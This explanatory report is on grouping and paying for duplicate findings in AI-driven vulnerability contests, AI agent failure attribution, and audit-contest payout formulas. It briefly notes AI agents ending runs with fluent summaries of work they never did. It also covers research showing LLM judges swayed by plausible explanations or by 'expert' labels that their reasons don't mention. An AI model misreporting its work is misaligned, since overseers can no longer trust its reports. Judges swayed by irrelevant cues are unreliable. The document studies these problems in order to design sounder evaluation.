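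The scoring also gave teams a reason to submit useful duplicates. Trail of Bits point out that a proof could get past a rival's patch and reduce the rival's accuracy. A duplicate earned no points directly, but it could lower a competitor's score by up to 6 points and add an error to its record. Since a team's own patch faced the same test, the best duplicate was one that the team's patch stopped and a rival's didn't. The sponsor wants such proofs because they expose incomplete repairs. By contrast, a thousand inputs that differ only in irrelevant bytes would hardly test a patch more thoroughly than one of them.

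### What happened in the final

Lacrosse's system produced over 1,200 proofs for a single planted vulnerability, then ran out of resources and crashed. It earned only 1.5 points for proofs in the whole competition. If DARPA had scored each proof separately, they would have earned at least 1,200 points, even if all had been submitted at the deadline, when proofs earned the fewest points. That is more than three times the winning score of 392.8.

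Because the competition paid only once per vulnerability, duplicate crashes earned nothing, but fuzzers still produced them. Systems had to remove the duplicates themselves to keep running. lkmidas recalls that in the first practice round, the 42-b3yond-6ug system couldn't sort crashes as fast as its fuzzers found them.

The teams mostly combined signatures with trial repair. According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, the second-place system grouped proofs with similar stack traces, then merged groups when one patch stopped both. Theori (2025), the third-place team, describes a similar process in which a language model also wrote a report on each remaining crash and tried to match it to known vulnerabilities. The winning team used *PatchIsland*, which checked crashes against its patches when they arrived and rechecked all waiting crashes whenever it made a new patch. Without the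 recheck, it could have spent time repairing duplicates that had arrived before the patch was ready.

Four of the seven systems also looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop all their proofs. Their patches were far more accurate than those of the other three:

| Team | Looked for smallest set of patches | Patches counted | Patch accuracy | Points lost to accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
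| Team Atlanta | Yes | 37 | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Yes | 24 | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | No | 63 | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | No | 60 | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | Yes | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Yes | 4 | 75.0% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | No | 3 | 33.3% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without accuracy penalties, it would have finished second, with 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220, and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

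Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks. They think this probably happened because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough of the duplicates. That fits the table, but another explanation is possible. The three systems that didn't look for the smallest set were also the only three that submitted patches for vulnerabilities they had no proof of. Such patches are riskier because the system can't check that they stop a crash. Theori also lost accuracy on proofs, where only 61.8% of its counted submissions were correct. Duplicate proofs didn't count, so duplication can't explain these errors.

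The late rule change may have hurt 42-b3yond-6ug, which earned the second-highest score for proofs but only 14.2 points for patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low patch score to a bug in how the system submitted patches. After DARPA's final ruling on duplicates, the team had written new components to select and submit patches, and lkmidas calls testing them so close to the deadline a nightmare. The bug may well have been in that new code. If so, the team lost far more points by rushing to adapt to the penalty for duplicate patches than it lost through the multiplier.

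Since the competition, developers have made removing duplicates a separate step. OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security, describes a new triage mode in OSS-CRS, a framework for running systems like these. The mode groups crashes after the bug-finding system produces them and before a patching system starts work.

### Five overflows in one function

The organizers planted five vulnerabilities in Shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, partly to test how well systems handled duplicates. All five were in one large function that reads settings files, and each let the function read past the end of a block of memory. The crashes had the same type and location except for line number. Systems that grouped crashes by function, or by general similarity, merged them.

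The organizers counted these as merging errors, but some systems had a better reason for treating the five overflows as one bug. They identified the same programming mistake in all five places and wrote patches that fixed every instance together. Three systems fixed some of the overflows without a proof of them, although two of the three normally needed a proof before they could write a patch.

Whether there was one root cause or five depends on how the sponsor reads the fix test. If two overflows share a root cause only when the smallest complete repair of one also stops the other, there are five, because each place needs its own check. The sponsor could instead count one root cause if a careful developer who understood the first overflow would have repaired the rest in the same change, which is probably true here. Jiang and colleagues chose this second reading for their font program, where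 six functions lacked the same length check.

The choice has a large effect on the payout. Suppose a team submits a proof of each overflow at the start of the task, along with either five separate patches or one patch that repairs all five. Leaving out bundles, accuracy penalties and the fall in value over time, DARPA's formula gives these scores:

| | Organizers count five vulnerabilities | Organizers count one vulnerability |
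|---|---|---|
| Five separate patches | 40 points | 2 points |
| One patch for all five | 16 points | 8 points |

If the organizers count five vulnerabilities, the separate patches earn 6 points each, while the combined patch earns 6 in total because DARPA awarded points per patch. If they count one vulnerability, a patch has to stop all five proofs, so each of the separate patches fails and counts as an error. The organizers counted five, so a system that identified the shared mistake and repaired it everywhere in one patch could earn less than half as many points as one that patched each line separately. DARPA could have removed this difference by awarding points for every vulnerability a patch repaired, but that would have rewarded the broad patches it wanted to discourage.

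A sponsor that wants to avoid paying for repetition should probably count the five overflows as one. After finding the first, a red team could find the others by reading the rest of the function, and the sponsor learns little from each further one. The sponsor should still collect all five proofs, because a system that discards four of them as duplicates may repair one line, detect that the crash has stopped, and leave the other four overflows unrepaired.

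### A timeout that hid other bugs

In pdfbox, a library for reading PDF files, the organizers placed six vulnerabilities behind one test program that extracts text. Four made the program run past its time limit, and two made it request too much memory. The systems found very few of them.

Timeouts are hard to tell apart, which was part of the problem. When a program reads past the end of a buffer, the crash report points to the line where it happened. When a program times out, the tester stops it from outside, at whatever line it has reached. The same endless loop can therefore leave different stack traces, while a rule that labels the failure "timeout" merges all four bugs.

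The other problem arose during the search for bugs, before any grouping. One of the timeouts was easy to trigger, and once a fuzzer had found it, test after test ended there. Zhang and colleagues report that this kept the systems from reaching the two memory bugs. No grouping rule can recover a bug that doesn't appear in any submitted finding. The payout rule gave teams good reason to look further, since another proof of the same timeout earned nothing, but their fuzzers kept running into it.

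A system could have got past the timeout by temporarily fixing the bug that caused it and fuzzing the fixed copy. None tried this, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the complexity and risk. The scoring might not have rewarded it anyway, because DARPA checked proofs on the original program, where an input meant to show a memory bug could trigger the easy timeout first and look like another duplicate. A sponsor that wants the deeper bugs would need to accept proofs that work on a copy with the known bugs fixed.

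## Grouping AI agents' failures by a written account of the cause

Trial repair needs a program that crashes and code that someone can patch, and AI agents often provide neither. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software (the harness) that executes its commands, returns the results and ends the run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program throws an exception where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently. It may even finish with a fluent summary of work it never did. Its behavior comes mostly from the model's numerical weights, so there is often no single line to repair. To group such failures, someone has to infer each cause from the record of the run and write it down.

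Experts also find it hard to identify the cause of a failure. Who&When is a benchmark of failed runs, each labelled by its makers with the step that caused the failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of these runs and thought the label was uncertain in 14. In another run from the benchmark, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem, so an engineer could reasonably blame either agent.

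Some failures have no wrong step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for an action that had made success impossible and found one in only 66. Most of the agents had given up while they could still have finished the task.

### From explanation to group

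In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) group agents' failures by written explanations of their causes. They tested 22 model-harness combinations on 347 variants of benchmark tasks, ranging from data analysis to customer service, and collected 1,244 failures.

Suppose an agent adds up sales figures and stops without saving the report the task required. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the record of the run and writes an explanation. In that explanation, the cause is that the agent never saved the file, and the trigger is a task that requires a saved file. The corrective action is to write the file, and the stage is the end of the task, after the computation.

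ProbeAgent joins these parts into one text and converts it to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. All the texts describe agents making mistakes, so their embeddings are much alike. In a check on 12 failures with three known causes, the average similarity was 0.704 for pairs with the same cause and 0.656 for pairs with different causes. ProbeAgent therefore subtracts the average of all the embeddings from each embedding before comparing them. In the check, this widened the gap between the two average similarities from 0.048 to 0.162.

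GPT-5.6 Sol then judges whether the failures in each of a sample of pairs have the same cause, and ProbeAgent uses the answers to set two thresholds. At least 90% of the sampled pairs above the upper threshold have the same cause, and at least 98% of those below the lower one have different causes. ProbeAgent links every pair above the upper threshold and none below the lower one. For pairs in between, GPT-5.6 Sol compares each failure with its nearest neighbors and decides which to link.

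A chain of links can join failures that have little in common, so each group of two or more must also meet a constraint:

(average similarity within the group) − (highest similarity between a member and an outsider) ≥ 0.02

For example, suppose A is an unsaved sales report, B is an unsaved database export, and C is a report that the agent tried to save in a folder it couldn't write to. The similarity is 0.70 for A and B, 0.60 for B and C, and 0.20 for A and C. Links from A to B and from B to C put all three in one group, with an average similarity of 0.50. If a failure outside the group has a similarity of 0.55 to C, the difference is −0.05 and the group fails the test. ProbeAgent then cuts the weakest link, between B and C. A and B now average 0.70, and the most similar failure outside their group is C, at 0.60, so the difference is 0.10 and they stay together.

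Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a description of each group, such as "stops after computing without delivering the required file". ProbeAgent accepts the description only if the model judges that it fits every failure in the group and none of the 15 nearest failures outside it. "Doesn't deliver a file" would be too broad because it also fits C. The 1,244 failures formed 565 groups, of which 536 received an acceptable description and 361 contained only one failure.

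The number of groups depends heavily on the required margin, which Huang and colleagues varied on a set of 961 failures. A sponsor paying $100 per group would have faced very different bills:

| Grouping rule | Groups | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Links only, no constraint | 23 | $2,300 |
| Margin of 0.05 | 505 | $50,500 |
| Margin of 0.20 | 665 | $66,500 |

Without the constraint, one group swallowed 650 of the 961 failures, which was almost certainly a huge merging error.

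### Checking the groups

Huang and colleagues withheld a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol then matched the withheld failures to the finished descriptions and compared each one with the first failure in its assigned group. It judged that the two had the same cause in 88.5% of the matches. On the set of 961, the figure was 91.8% with the constraint and 78.0% without it.

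This is weaker evidence than it looks. The same model wrote the explanations and descriptions, made the matches and confirmed them, so the test can miss mistakes the model makes consistently. The test also excludes failures that matched no description. It does little to detect splitting errors, which matter most to a sponsor worried about parameter spam. If ProbeAgent had split one cause into ten groups, a withheld failure placed in any of the ten would count as correct.

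Two human annotators checked 30 of the withheld failures, each paired with its assigned description and a similar one from another group. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. Some of the alternatives they didn't reject may have described the same cause, which would mean that ProbeAgent had split one cause across groups.

ProbeAgent also tests whether an error recurs. It builds "sibling" tasks that keep the supposed trigger but change the subject, data or output format, and runs the same agent on them. It tested 119 explanations this way. For 48 of them, the error recurred in none of at least three siblings. For 26 it recurred in some siblings but fewer than two-thirds, and for 20 it recurred in at least two-thirds. The other 25 had too few siblings to judge. Of the 565 groups, 404 had no sibling test. A failure that doesn't recur can still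 be real, but the sponsor has less reason to pay for it as a general defect.

### XBOW's four views of a finding

XBOW sells an AI agent for penetration testing: it attacks customers' systems, with their permission, to find security holes. The agent often finds the same weakness at many web addresses and with many parameters, so it unintentionally produces something like parameter spam. In *Engineering the Impossible*, XBOW engineer Adrian Losada describes how the company removes duplicates.

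Losada explains that the right rule depends on the type of weakness. If a misconfigured application shows its internal error messages to visitors, the same fault may appear at dozens of addresses, and the customer needs only one report. But with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run malicious code, two vulnerable parameters on the same page may need separate repairs.

XBOW therefore splits each finding into four views: a description of the weakness, the steps to reproduce it, its location and its impact. It embeds each view separately, measures how similar two findings are on each view, and combines the four similarities in a weighted sum. If the sum passes a threshold, XBOW treats the findings as duplicates. The weights and the threshold vary by type of weakness.

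For example, suppose two findings have a similarity of 0.9 in every view except location, where it is 0.2. If location has a weight of 0.1 and the other three views 0.3 each, the weighted sum is 0.83. If location has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the sum is 0.41. With a threshold of 0.7, the findings count as duplicates under the first set of weights and as separate under the second.

Before embedding the description, XBOW removes web addresses and replaces identifiers with placeholders, so the profile pages of user 1 and user 2 count as one location. This blocks the simplest sweep, in which an agent tries the same attack on one user after another.

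To choose the weights, XBOW's analysts sorted real findings into clusters over several weeks. A program then tried many settings and kept the ones that best reproduced the analysts' clusters for each type. Losada reports about 90% agreement, but on the same data XBOW used to choose the settings, so agreement on new findings could be lower. He also says the system removed about 90% of duplicates and cut reported findings by about 30%. He doesn't separately report how often the system wrongly merged distinct vulnerabilities, so a customer can't tell how many it hid.

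XBOW wrote both the agent and the filter. But an outside red team would have a reason to label its findings as a type for which location counts heavily, because it would then be paid for each address. So the sponsor would need to assign the type itself.

### When the red team writes the explanation

Descriptions of the same cause vary even when nobody gains from it. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) notes that language models searching for vulnerabilities often describe one root cause in different words or place it in different parts of the code, and that some of their reports combine several causes. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that the titles of agents' failures varied similarly, though most of the failures came down to a few patterns. Its clusters depended on the threshold and the embedding model.

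A paid red team can add to this variety on purpose. In the warehouse example, it could report that low sun overexposes the camera, that the planner treats a blank image as valid, and that the robot doesn't slow down when it can't see. Each account is true and suggests a sensible repair, and any one of the repairs might stop all 270 glare failures. But a system that compares the text of causes and corrective actions could still count three defects.

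The sponsor can make this harder by checking the account against evidence it collects itself. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this for AI agents that look for bugs in Windows. They rerun each crashing program on fresh machines, and a language model compares the agent's account of the cause with the recorded crashes. The same model applies the fix test to spot duplicates, allowing only a minimal repair. The researchers estimate a bounty for each unique bug. The model rejected all 30 test reports that paired a real crash with a false cause. It also correctly sorted 48 reports of ten known bugs, while grouping the same reports by call stack produced 20 groups.

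Language models can also compare ordinary software bugs well. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a model applied much the same test to pairs of bugs. It found 97.6% of the matches that experts had confirmed, and 98.8% of the matches it reported were correct. One team in DARPA's contest treated crashes as duplicates if two of three language models agreed. But these models had crash reports or code to compare, which are much firmer evidence than a written account of why an agent stopped early.

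A persuasive account can also sway the judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary plausible explanations shifted models' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did, even though the answer being judged stayed the same. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed how often a model chose the first by up to 18 percentage points, and the models' written reasons almost never mentioned the labels. Sponsors should therefore at least hide the red team's identity from the judge.

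A model can also wrongly attribute similar-looking failures to one cause. ProbeAgent checks descriptions against nearby failures outside the group, which catches those that are too broad. But a description such as "saves the file too late or in the wrong place" could pass this check even though it covers two defects.

### How often models name the right step

Models often misidentify the cause of a failure, even when they have no incentive to mislead. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave recent models the records of failed runs from Who&When and asked which step had caused each failure. The strongest models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the experts' labels in 43% to 52% of short runs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of long runs (29 steps on average). GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes ProbeAgent's explanations,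 scored 51% on short runs and 25% on long ones.

More evidence improves accuracy. In tests of somewhat older models, Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) raised accuracy from 17% to 30% by showing the model each agent's inputs and setup as well as its outputs, and to 33% by letting the model rerun the system.

Bad labels make some of these scores too low. Ma and colleagues separated their 29 runs into clear and uncertain cases, and GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Shortcuts can make scores too high. In the failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step without seeing the rest of the run. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs of a text-game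 agent, because the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors and their wording made them identifiable.

### Changing one factor and rerunning

Better evidence comes from changing the suspected cause, keeping everything else the same and running the system again. In the warehouse, the sponsor could replay all 300 failures with the sun overhead but the same floor and objects. The 270 glare failures should stop and the other 30 should continue.

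ProbeAgent's siblings instead keep the trigger and change the rest. Suppose the explanation given for a group of failures is long spreadsheets, but the real cause is that the agent never saves its work. The agent will fail every sibling with a long spreadsheet, so the explanation will seem right. A task with a short spreadsheet would expose the mistake. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a forerunner that tests single answers rather than agents, does use such contrasts. When it describes a group, it pairs some of the failures with the most similar successes.

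Ma and colleagues treat each explanation as a hypothesis. Their system edits the plan or instruction at the suspected step and reruns the agents from there three times. They count a hypothesis as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit but make little or no progress. On the easier tasks, 35% of hypotheses were validated, 24% refuted and 29% inconclusive, and the rest were partly validated. On a harder set, 58% were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. One agent, for instance, had no way to jump to the bottom of a web page.

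Agents behave differently from run to run, so an agent that succeeds after one of its actions is replaced may just have been lucky. To check for this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a simulated online shop to its exact state before the suspected step, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action as a placebo. They use only failures that had usually recurred in earlier reruns, yet restarting from a random step with nothing changed still led to success 27.7% of the time. The best model at diagnosis, Grok 4.7, chose replacements that succeeded in 55.8% of reruns, compared with about 4.5% for the original actions at the same steps.

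A red team can also exploit luck. If an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a team that tries ten irrelevant changes, with one rerun each, has a 97% chance of seeing the agent succeed at least once. It could then report whatever it changed in that run as the cause of the original failure. The sponsor should do the reruns itself, and decide how many to do before it sees any results.

Some failures happen only when two things go wrong together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that changing one at a time can make each look fully responsible, so a sponsor could pay twice for one failure. Ma and colleagues also found that several different changes may each prevent the same failure, so a successful rerun doesn't prove that the team has named the only cause.

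The sponsor can apply the fix test to agents too. For the unsaved files, the repair might be a standing instruction to save all required files before stopping. If the instruction prevents A and B but not C, the grouping is right. The repair must not do the agent's work for it, since an instruction containing the answer would prevent almost any failure. Canale and Soulis guard against this by removing free-text comments from the replacement action, so the diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent.

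These tests can be expensive. In Huang and colleagues' replays, a run used an average of 112,000 to 3.49 million input tokens (pieces of text), depending on the agent. Five reruns with a change and five without would take roughly 1 to 35 million input tokens per finding. A sponsor could use the written explanations to decide which findings to compare, and rerun the agents only when the payment depends on the result.

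## Smart-contract audit contests: payouts that shrink with each duplicate

Once a sponsor has grouped its findings, it has to decide what to pay for duplicates. DARPA paid nothing extra for a second proof of the same vulnerability. Audit contests for smart contracts pay everyone who reports a vulnerability, but each person gets less as more people report it.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often holds money, and a bug may let a thief take that money. In an audit contest, the developer (the sponsor) puts up a prize pool before launch, and anyone who registers can search the code for bugs, typically for one to three weeks. Code4rena, the company that invented the format, says an average of more than 100 researchers take part in each contest. They all search the same code, so they often find the same bugs.

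A judge decides which reports are valid, how severe they are and which are duplicates. A high-severity vulnerability is worth 10 shares and a medium-severity one is worth 3, and the platform divides the pool in proportion to the shares each auditor holds. Duplicates still take up the judge's time, but the sponsor's bill is fixed in advance, so any prize money paid for them reduces the other auditors' payouts.

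### How Code4rena treated repeats

Code4rena's *Judging criteria* use the fix test, so judges had to decide which repairs were reasonable, as DARPA's organizers did. If one auditor submitted several reports with the same root cause, the payout formula counted them as one. An auditor who submitted 300 variations of an attack would earn no more than one who submitted a single variation, provided the judge grouped all 300 together.

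Reports in a group didn't all earn the same amount. For full credit, an auditor had to identify the root cause and demonstrate the worst damage it could do. The judge could give weaker reports 25%, 50% or 75% credit, and the report chosen for publication earned a 30% bonus. In an example from Code4rena's *Awarding*, only one auditor finds a certain high-severity vulnerability, while 19 others find a different one. The first auditor gets $4,798.84 and the other 19 share about $201, with individual payouts ranging from $22.16 for the published report to $4.26 for each report with quarter credit.

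A report with partial credit still counted as a full duplicate in calculating the total award for a group of duplicates. Code4rena's *Historical info* shows that, before April 2024, reducing a report's credit affected only its author's pay. Afterwards, the group members split a fixed total according to their credit, so reducing one report's credit raised the pay for the others.

### Which rules are still in use

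Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it was shutting down and would complete the contests already running (BlockBeats, *Code4rena has announced its shutdown*, 2026). Sherlock, a competitor, now lists its contest rules as deprecated and has replaced the contests with Audit Engine, a service in which an AI judging system consolidates duplicates. Cantina and HackenProof still publish contest rules.

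The main formulas can all be written as s(n), the shares that each of n claimants gets for a high-severity vulnerability. Code4rena's final version was:

s(n) = 10 × 0.85^(n−1) / n

Dividing by n splits the shares equally among the claimants, and the power of 0.85 cuts the group's total by 15% for each additional claimant. An earlier version of the formula used 0.9.

Cantina gives a different formula:

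s(n) = 10 / (1 + 0.8(n − 1))

However, the examples beside this formula, 4.5 points each for two claimants and 2.7 each for three, fit Code4rena's earlier formula instead. Another Cantina page has 0.9^(n−1) without dividing by n, but also gives 2.7 points for three claimants. Since the same examples appear in Cantina's older page *Prize-pot Distribution*, Cantina probably pays by Code4rena's formula and has misprinted it in both places.

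An older proposal, made for bug bounties, halves each claimant's payment whenever another claimant appears:

s(n) = 10 / 2^(n−1)

| Claimants | Code4rena (0.85) | Earlier Code4rena (0.9) | Cantina as printed | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 4.50 | 5.56 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.70 | 3.85 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.94 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 2.38 | 0.63 |

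### When a second account pays

Counting one auditor's repeats as one report doesn't help if the auditor has several accounts. Suppose there are n claims for a vulnerability and one of them belongs to a cheat. The cheat now makes a Sybil submission from a second account. There are n + 1 claims, and the cheat holds two of them, so the cheat's shares go from s(n) to 2s(n + 1). A second copy therefore never pays if, for every n:

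s(n + 1) ≤ s(n) / 2

Halving meets this condition exactly. More copies don't help either, because k copies would earn k/2^(k−1) times the original payment, which is never more than the original.

Under Code4rena's rule, submitting a second copy multiplies the cheat's shares by 1.7n/(n + 1), where n is the number of submissions of the same finding before the second copy. With no rivals (n = 1), the cheat loses 15%. With one honest rival (n = 2), the cheat gains about 13%, going from 4.25 shares to 4.82, while the rival's shares fall from 4.25 to 2.41.

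| Honest rivals | Code4rena (0.85) | Earlier Code4rena (0.9) | Cantina as printed | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15% | −10% | +11% | 0% |
| 1 | +13% | +20% | +38% | 0% |
| 2 | +28% | +35% | +53% | 0% |
| 3 | +36% | +44% | +62% | 0% |

Under Cantina's formula as printed, even a sole finder would gain by submitting a second copy of the same finding, and with enough copies the finder's shares would approach 12.5 instead of 10. If Cantina actually uses the 0.9 formula, a sole finder loses by cheating there too.

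Nethermind, a blockchain company, runs a similar contest for AI agents. Its *Reward Distribution* gives a high-severity finding a weight of 16 and subtracts only 1 for each duplicate. If every report earns the reduced weight, an agent that is the only one to find a flaw can raise its total from 16 to 30 by submitting the finding twice. If the reports split the weight, submitting twice lowers that agent's total to 15, but it would gain 24% if one rival had also reported the flaw.

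*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025), an article for the audit firm Electisec, makes the same comparison for up to 19 copies. With one honest rival, submitting two to six copies earns more than submitting a single report under the 0.9 formula. Under the 0.85 formula, only two or three copies earn more.

The cheat's main difficulty is not knowing during the contest how many rivals have found the same bug. Suppose there is either one rival or none. Under the 0.85 formula, submitting a second copy gains the cheat 0.57 shares if there is a rival and loses 1.5 if there isn't, so the cheat has to be at least 73% sure that one exists. Under the 0.9 formula, 53% was enough. The change from 0.9 to 0.85 helped, but cheating can still pay on popular bugs.

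Live judging, in which judges sort reports while the contest is running, removes some of this uncertainty. Drastic Watermelon describes a cheat who submits each finding once, waits for the judge to mark some as duplicates, and then adds copies of those. With three claims already in, adding two copies would raise the cheat's total from 2.7 points to 3.94 under the 0.9 formula. Under the 0.85 formula, the total would rise from 2.41 to 3.13, still a 30% gain. Zellic, which owned Code4rena, had added live judging by August 2025. Code4rena could have kept most of the benefits of live judging by hiding duplicate labels until the deadline.

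### Why a shared pool makes cheating more profitable

Drastic Watermelon calculates profit in points. But the prize pool is fixed, so each point is worth more when the total number of points falls. A cheat who reduces a rival's points also gains from that increase.

Suppose auditors A and B both find one high-severity vulnerability, C alone finds another, and the pool is $50,000. Leaving out bonuses, Code4rena's formula pays them as follows:

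| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits once | $11,486 | $11,486 | $27,027 |
| A submits a second copy | $13,982 | $6,991 | $29,028 |

A's shares rise by 13%, but A's pay rises by 22%. C also benefits, and so has little reason to complain.

Even halving the shares for each copy of A and B's finding wouldn't prevent this. A would still have 5 shares after cheating, but B would have 2.5 instead of 5, so A's pay would rise from $12,500 to $14,286.

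No formula based only on the number of claims can prevent it in every contest. If A and B's vulnerability is the only valid one, they each get half the pool, whatever the value of s(2). If A then submits a second copy, A has two of the three equal claims and gets two-thirds of the pool.

The sponsor could instead set a fixed price per share and keep any money left over. Halving would then work as intended. But the sponsor would save money each time the judge merged two findings, which would give it a reason to favor merging that it doesn't have with a fixed pool.

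HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* say that submitting an issue under several accounts doesn't bring in more money. Whether that is true depends on how one reads the formula, 0.9^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of reports of an issue. The result would normally be each person's share, but HackenProof's worked example treats it as the weight of the whole issue and divides it by n again to get each share. In the example, the pool is $40,000, and one, two and three people report issues A, B and C respectively. If one of the people who reported B submits a second copy, that person's pay falls from $5,233 to $4,675 with the double division. With a single division, it would rise from $6,642 to $8,244.

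The double division may be a mistake, but it resists cheating much better. One of issue C's three reporters could still gain about 7% by submitting a second copy. The rule also sharply cuts honest auditors' pay when others find the same issue. Each of C's reporters gets $2,093, while A's sole reporter gets more than $23,000.

### What halving costs honest finders

Any rule that meets the Sybil condition must sharply reduce payments to honest finders who report the same vulnerability. Each additional claim must at least halve the payment per claimant, so n claimants can get at most s(1)/2^(n−1) each. If a sole finder would earn $1,000, five finders would get at most $62.50 each, or $312.50 together.

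A lottery would make the prize look bigger without changing the average payout. Each of the five could have a 20% chance of winning $312.50, which still averages $62.50.

Low pay for bugs that many auditors find encourages them to look for obscure ones, which is usually what the sponsor wants. But it could also leave an obvious, serious bug unreported if every auditor expects someone else to report it. Code4rena required most auditors to include a working demonstration with each high- or medium-severity report on the most common kind of smart contract. An auditor who expects to earn $17 for that work, as in the example with 19 duplicates, may decide not to do it.

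Code4rena ran Zellic's AI auditing tool, V12, on the code in every contest and shared what the tool found, typically within the first two days. Auditors earned nothing for those vulnerabilities or for duplicates of them. The competition therefore excluded bugs that software could easily find, but the sponsor still learned about them.

Paying only the first person to report a vulnerability would also make extra accounts useless, and most bug bounties work this way. But it turns the search into a race, and an auditor who spends a week proving a difficult vulnerability can go unpaid because someone else reported it an hour earlier. Cantina's contests ignore the time of submission.

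### Paying one team less for each repeat

A sponsor who hires a single red team has no rival claimants to worry about, only the team's own repeats. Code4rena's answer was to pay nothing for them. The sponsor could also pay V for the first finding in a cluster and multiply the payment by d, a number between 0 and 1, for each later one. The total for k findings is then:

V + Vd + Vd² + … + Vd^(k−1) = V(1 − d^k) / (1 − d)

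The total payout stays below V/(1 − d), however many findings the team submits. With V = $100, the limit is $200 if d is 0.5 and $1,000 if d is 0.9.

Paying something for repeats makes sense if a few more examples would help an engineer diagnose the defect or test a repair. The value of d determines how many the sponsor is likely to get. If V is $100 and each repeat costs the team $1 to produce, the team will stop after 7 findings when d is 0.5 and after 44 when d is 0.9. In a simulator, repeats can cost far less than $1, so a team may submit many more, but the limit on the sponsor's bill still holds.

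Decay also reduces what a team loses when the sponsor wrongly merges failures. If the sponsor counts a team's new failure as the third in an existing cluster, the team gets a quarter of the full price at d = 0.5, rather than the nothing it would get under a rule that pays only once per cluster.

If several teams take part, the sponsor has to decide whose findings count towards the decay. If each team has its own count, a team can open a second account and start again at full price. A shared count removes that advantage, because the payment depends only on a finding's place in the sequence, but one team could then submit many findings in a cluster early and reduce what its rivals earn. After seven findings from that team, an honest rival's first finding would earn only $0.78 at d = 0.5.

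### Making one cause look like two

Lower pay for repeats gives a team a reason to disguise them. Suppose it has k findings with one root cause and can vary them so that the sponsor sees two clusters, one of j findings and one of k − j. Its pay rises by:

V(1 − d^j)(1 − d^(k−j)) / (1 − d)

For ten findings split into two clusters of five, with V = $100, this gives:

| Payment for repeats | One cluster | Two clusters | Gain |
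|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Each worth half the last (d = 0.5) | $200 | $388 | $188 |
| Each worth 90% of the last (d = 0.9) | $651 | $819 | $168 |
| Full price (d = 1) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

Disguising repeats gains nothing if the sponsor pays full price for each one, but any reduction makes it worthwhile. For very large clusters, the gain from splitting approaches V/(1 − d), the limit on what a whole cluster can earn. That limit is $100 if repeats earn nothing and $1,000 if d is 0.9, so a gentle reduction can reward disguise more than a steep one. A team with only a few repeats gains less from splitting at d = 0.9 than if repeats earned nothing. The sponsor should therefore choose d based on how many repeats the team can produce and how easily it could fool the grouping rule.

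Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, describe a similar problem in research contests where each accepted improvement becomes the new starting point. If the sponsor pays a bonus per improvement, a solver can split one improvement into ten and collect nine extra bonuses. Zanolini and Le recommend paying for the amount of progress, so that the pieces together earn the same as the whole. That works because the contest has a score on which gains add up, but failures rarely have such a score. A sponsor could pay for the harm each repair prevents, but would then need a reliable estimate of that harm.

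Findings that look like one problem split into several can be legitimately separate. *SPECA* (2026) tested an AI auditing system on a four-week contest with a $2 million pool, covering 11 separate programs that run the Ethereum blockchain. The contest drew 366 submissions, of which 101 were valid. When the researchers checked the other programs for a problem found in one, they found the same missing safeguard in a second. In another case, a limit that one program failed to enforce led to three more findings elsewhere. These count as different findings under the fix test because each program needs its own repair, even though one idea led to them. The sponsor would want a team to check all 11 programs for related problems.

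### Disputes over grouping

An auditor can gain far more by persuading the judge to split a group of duplicates than by opening a second account. If A persuades the judge that A's and B's reports have different root causes, each becomes a sole finder and goes from 4.25 shares to 10. In the $50,000 example, all three auditors would then get $16,667. A and B would each earn 45% more, and C would lose more than $10,000. So A and B would want the judge to separate their reports, while C would want them kept together.

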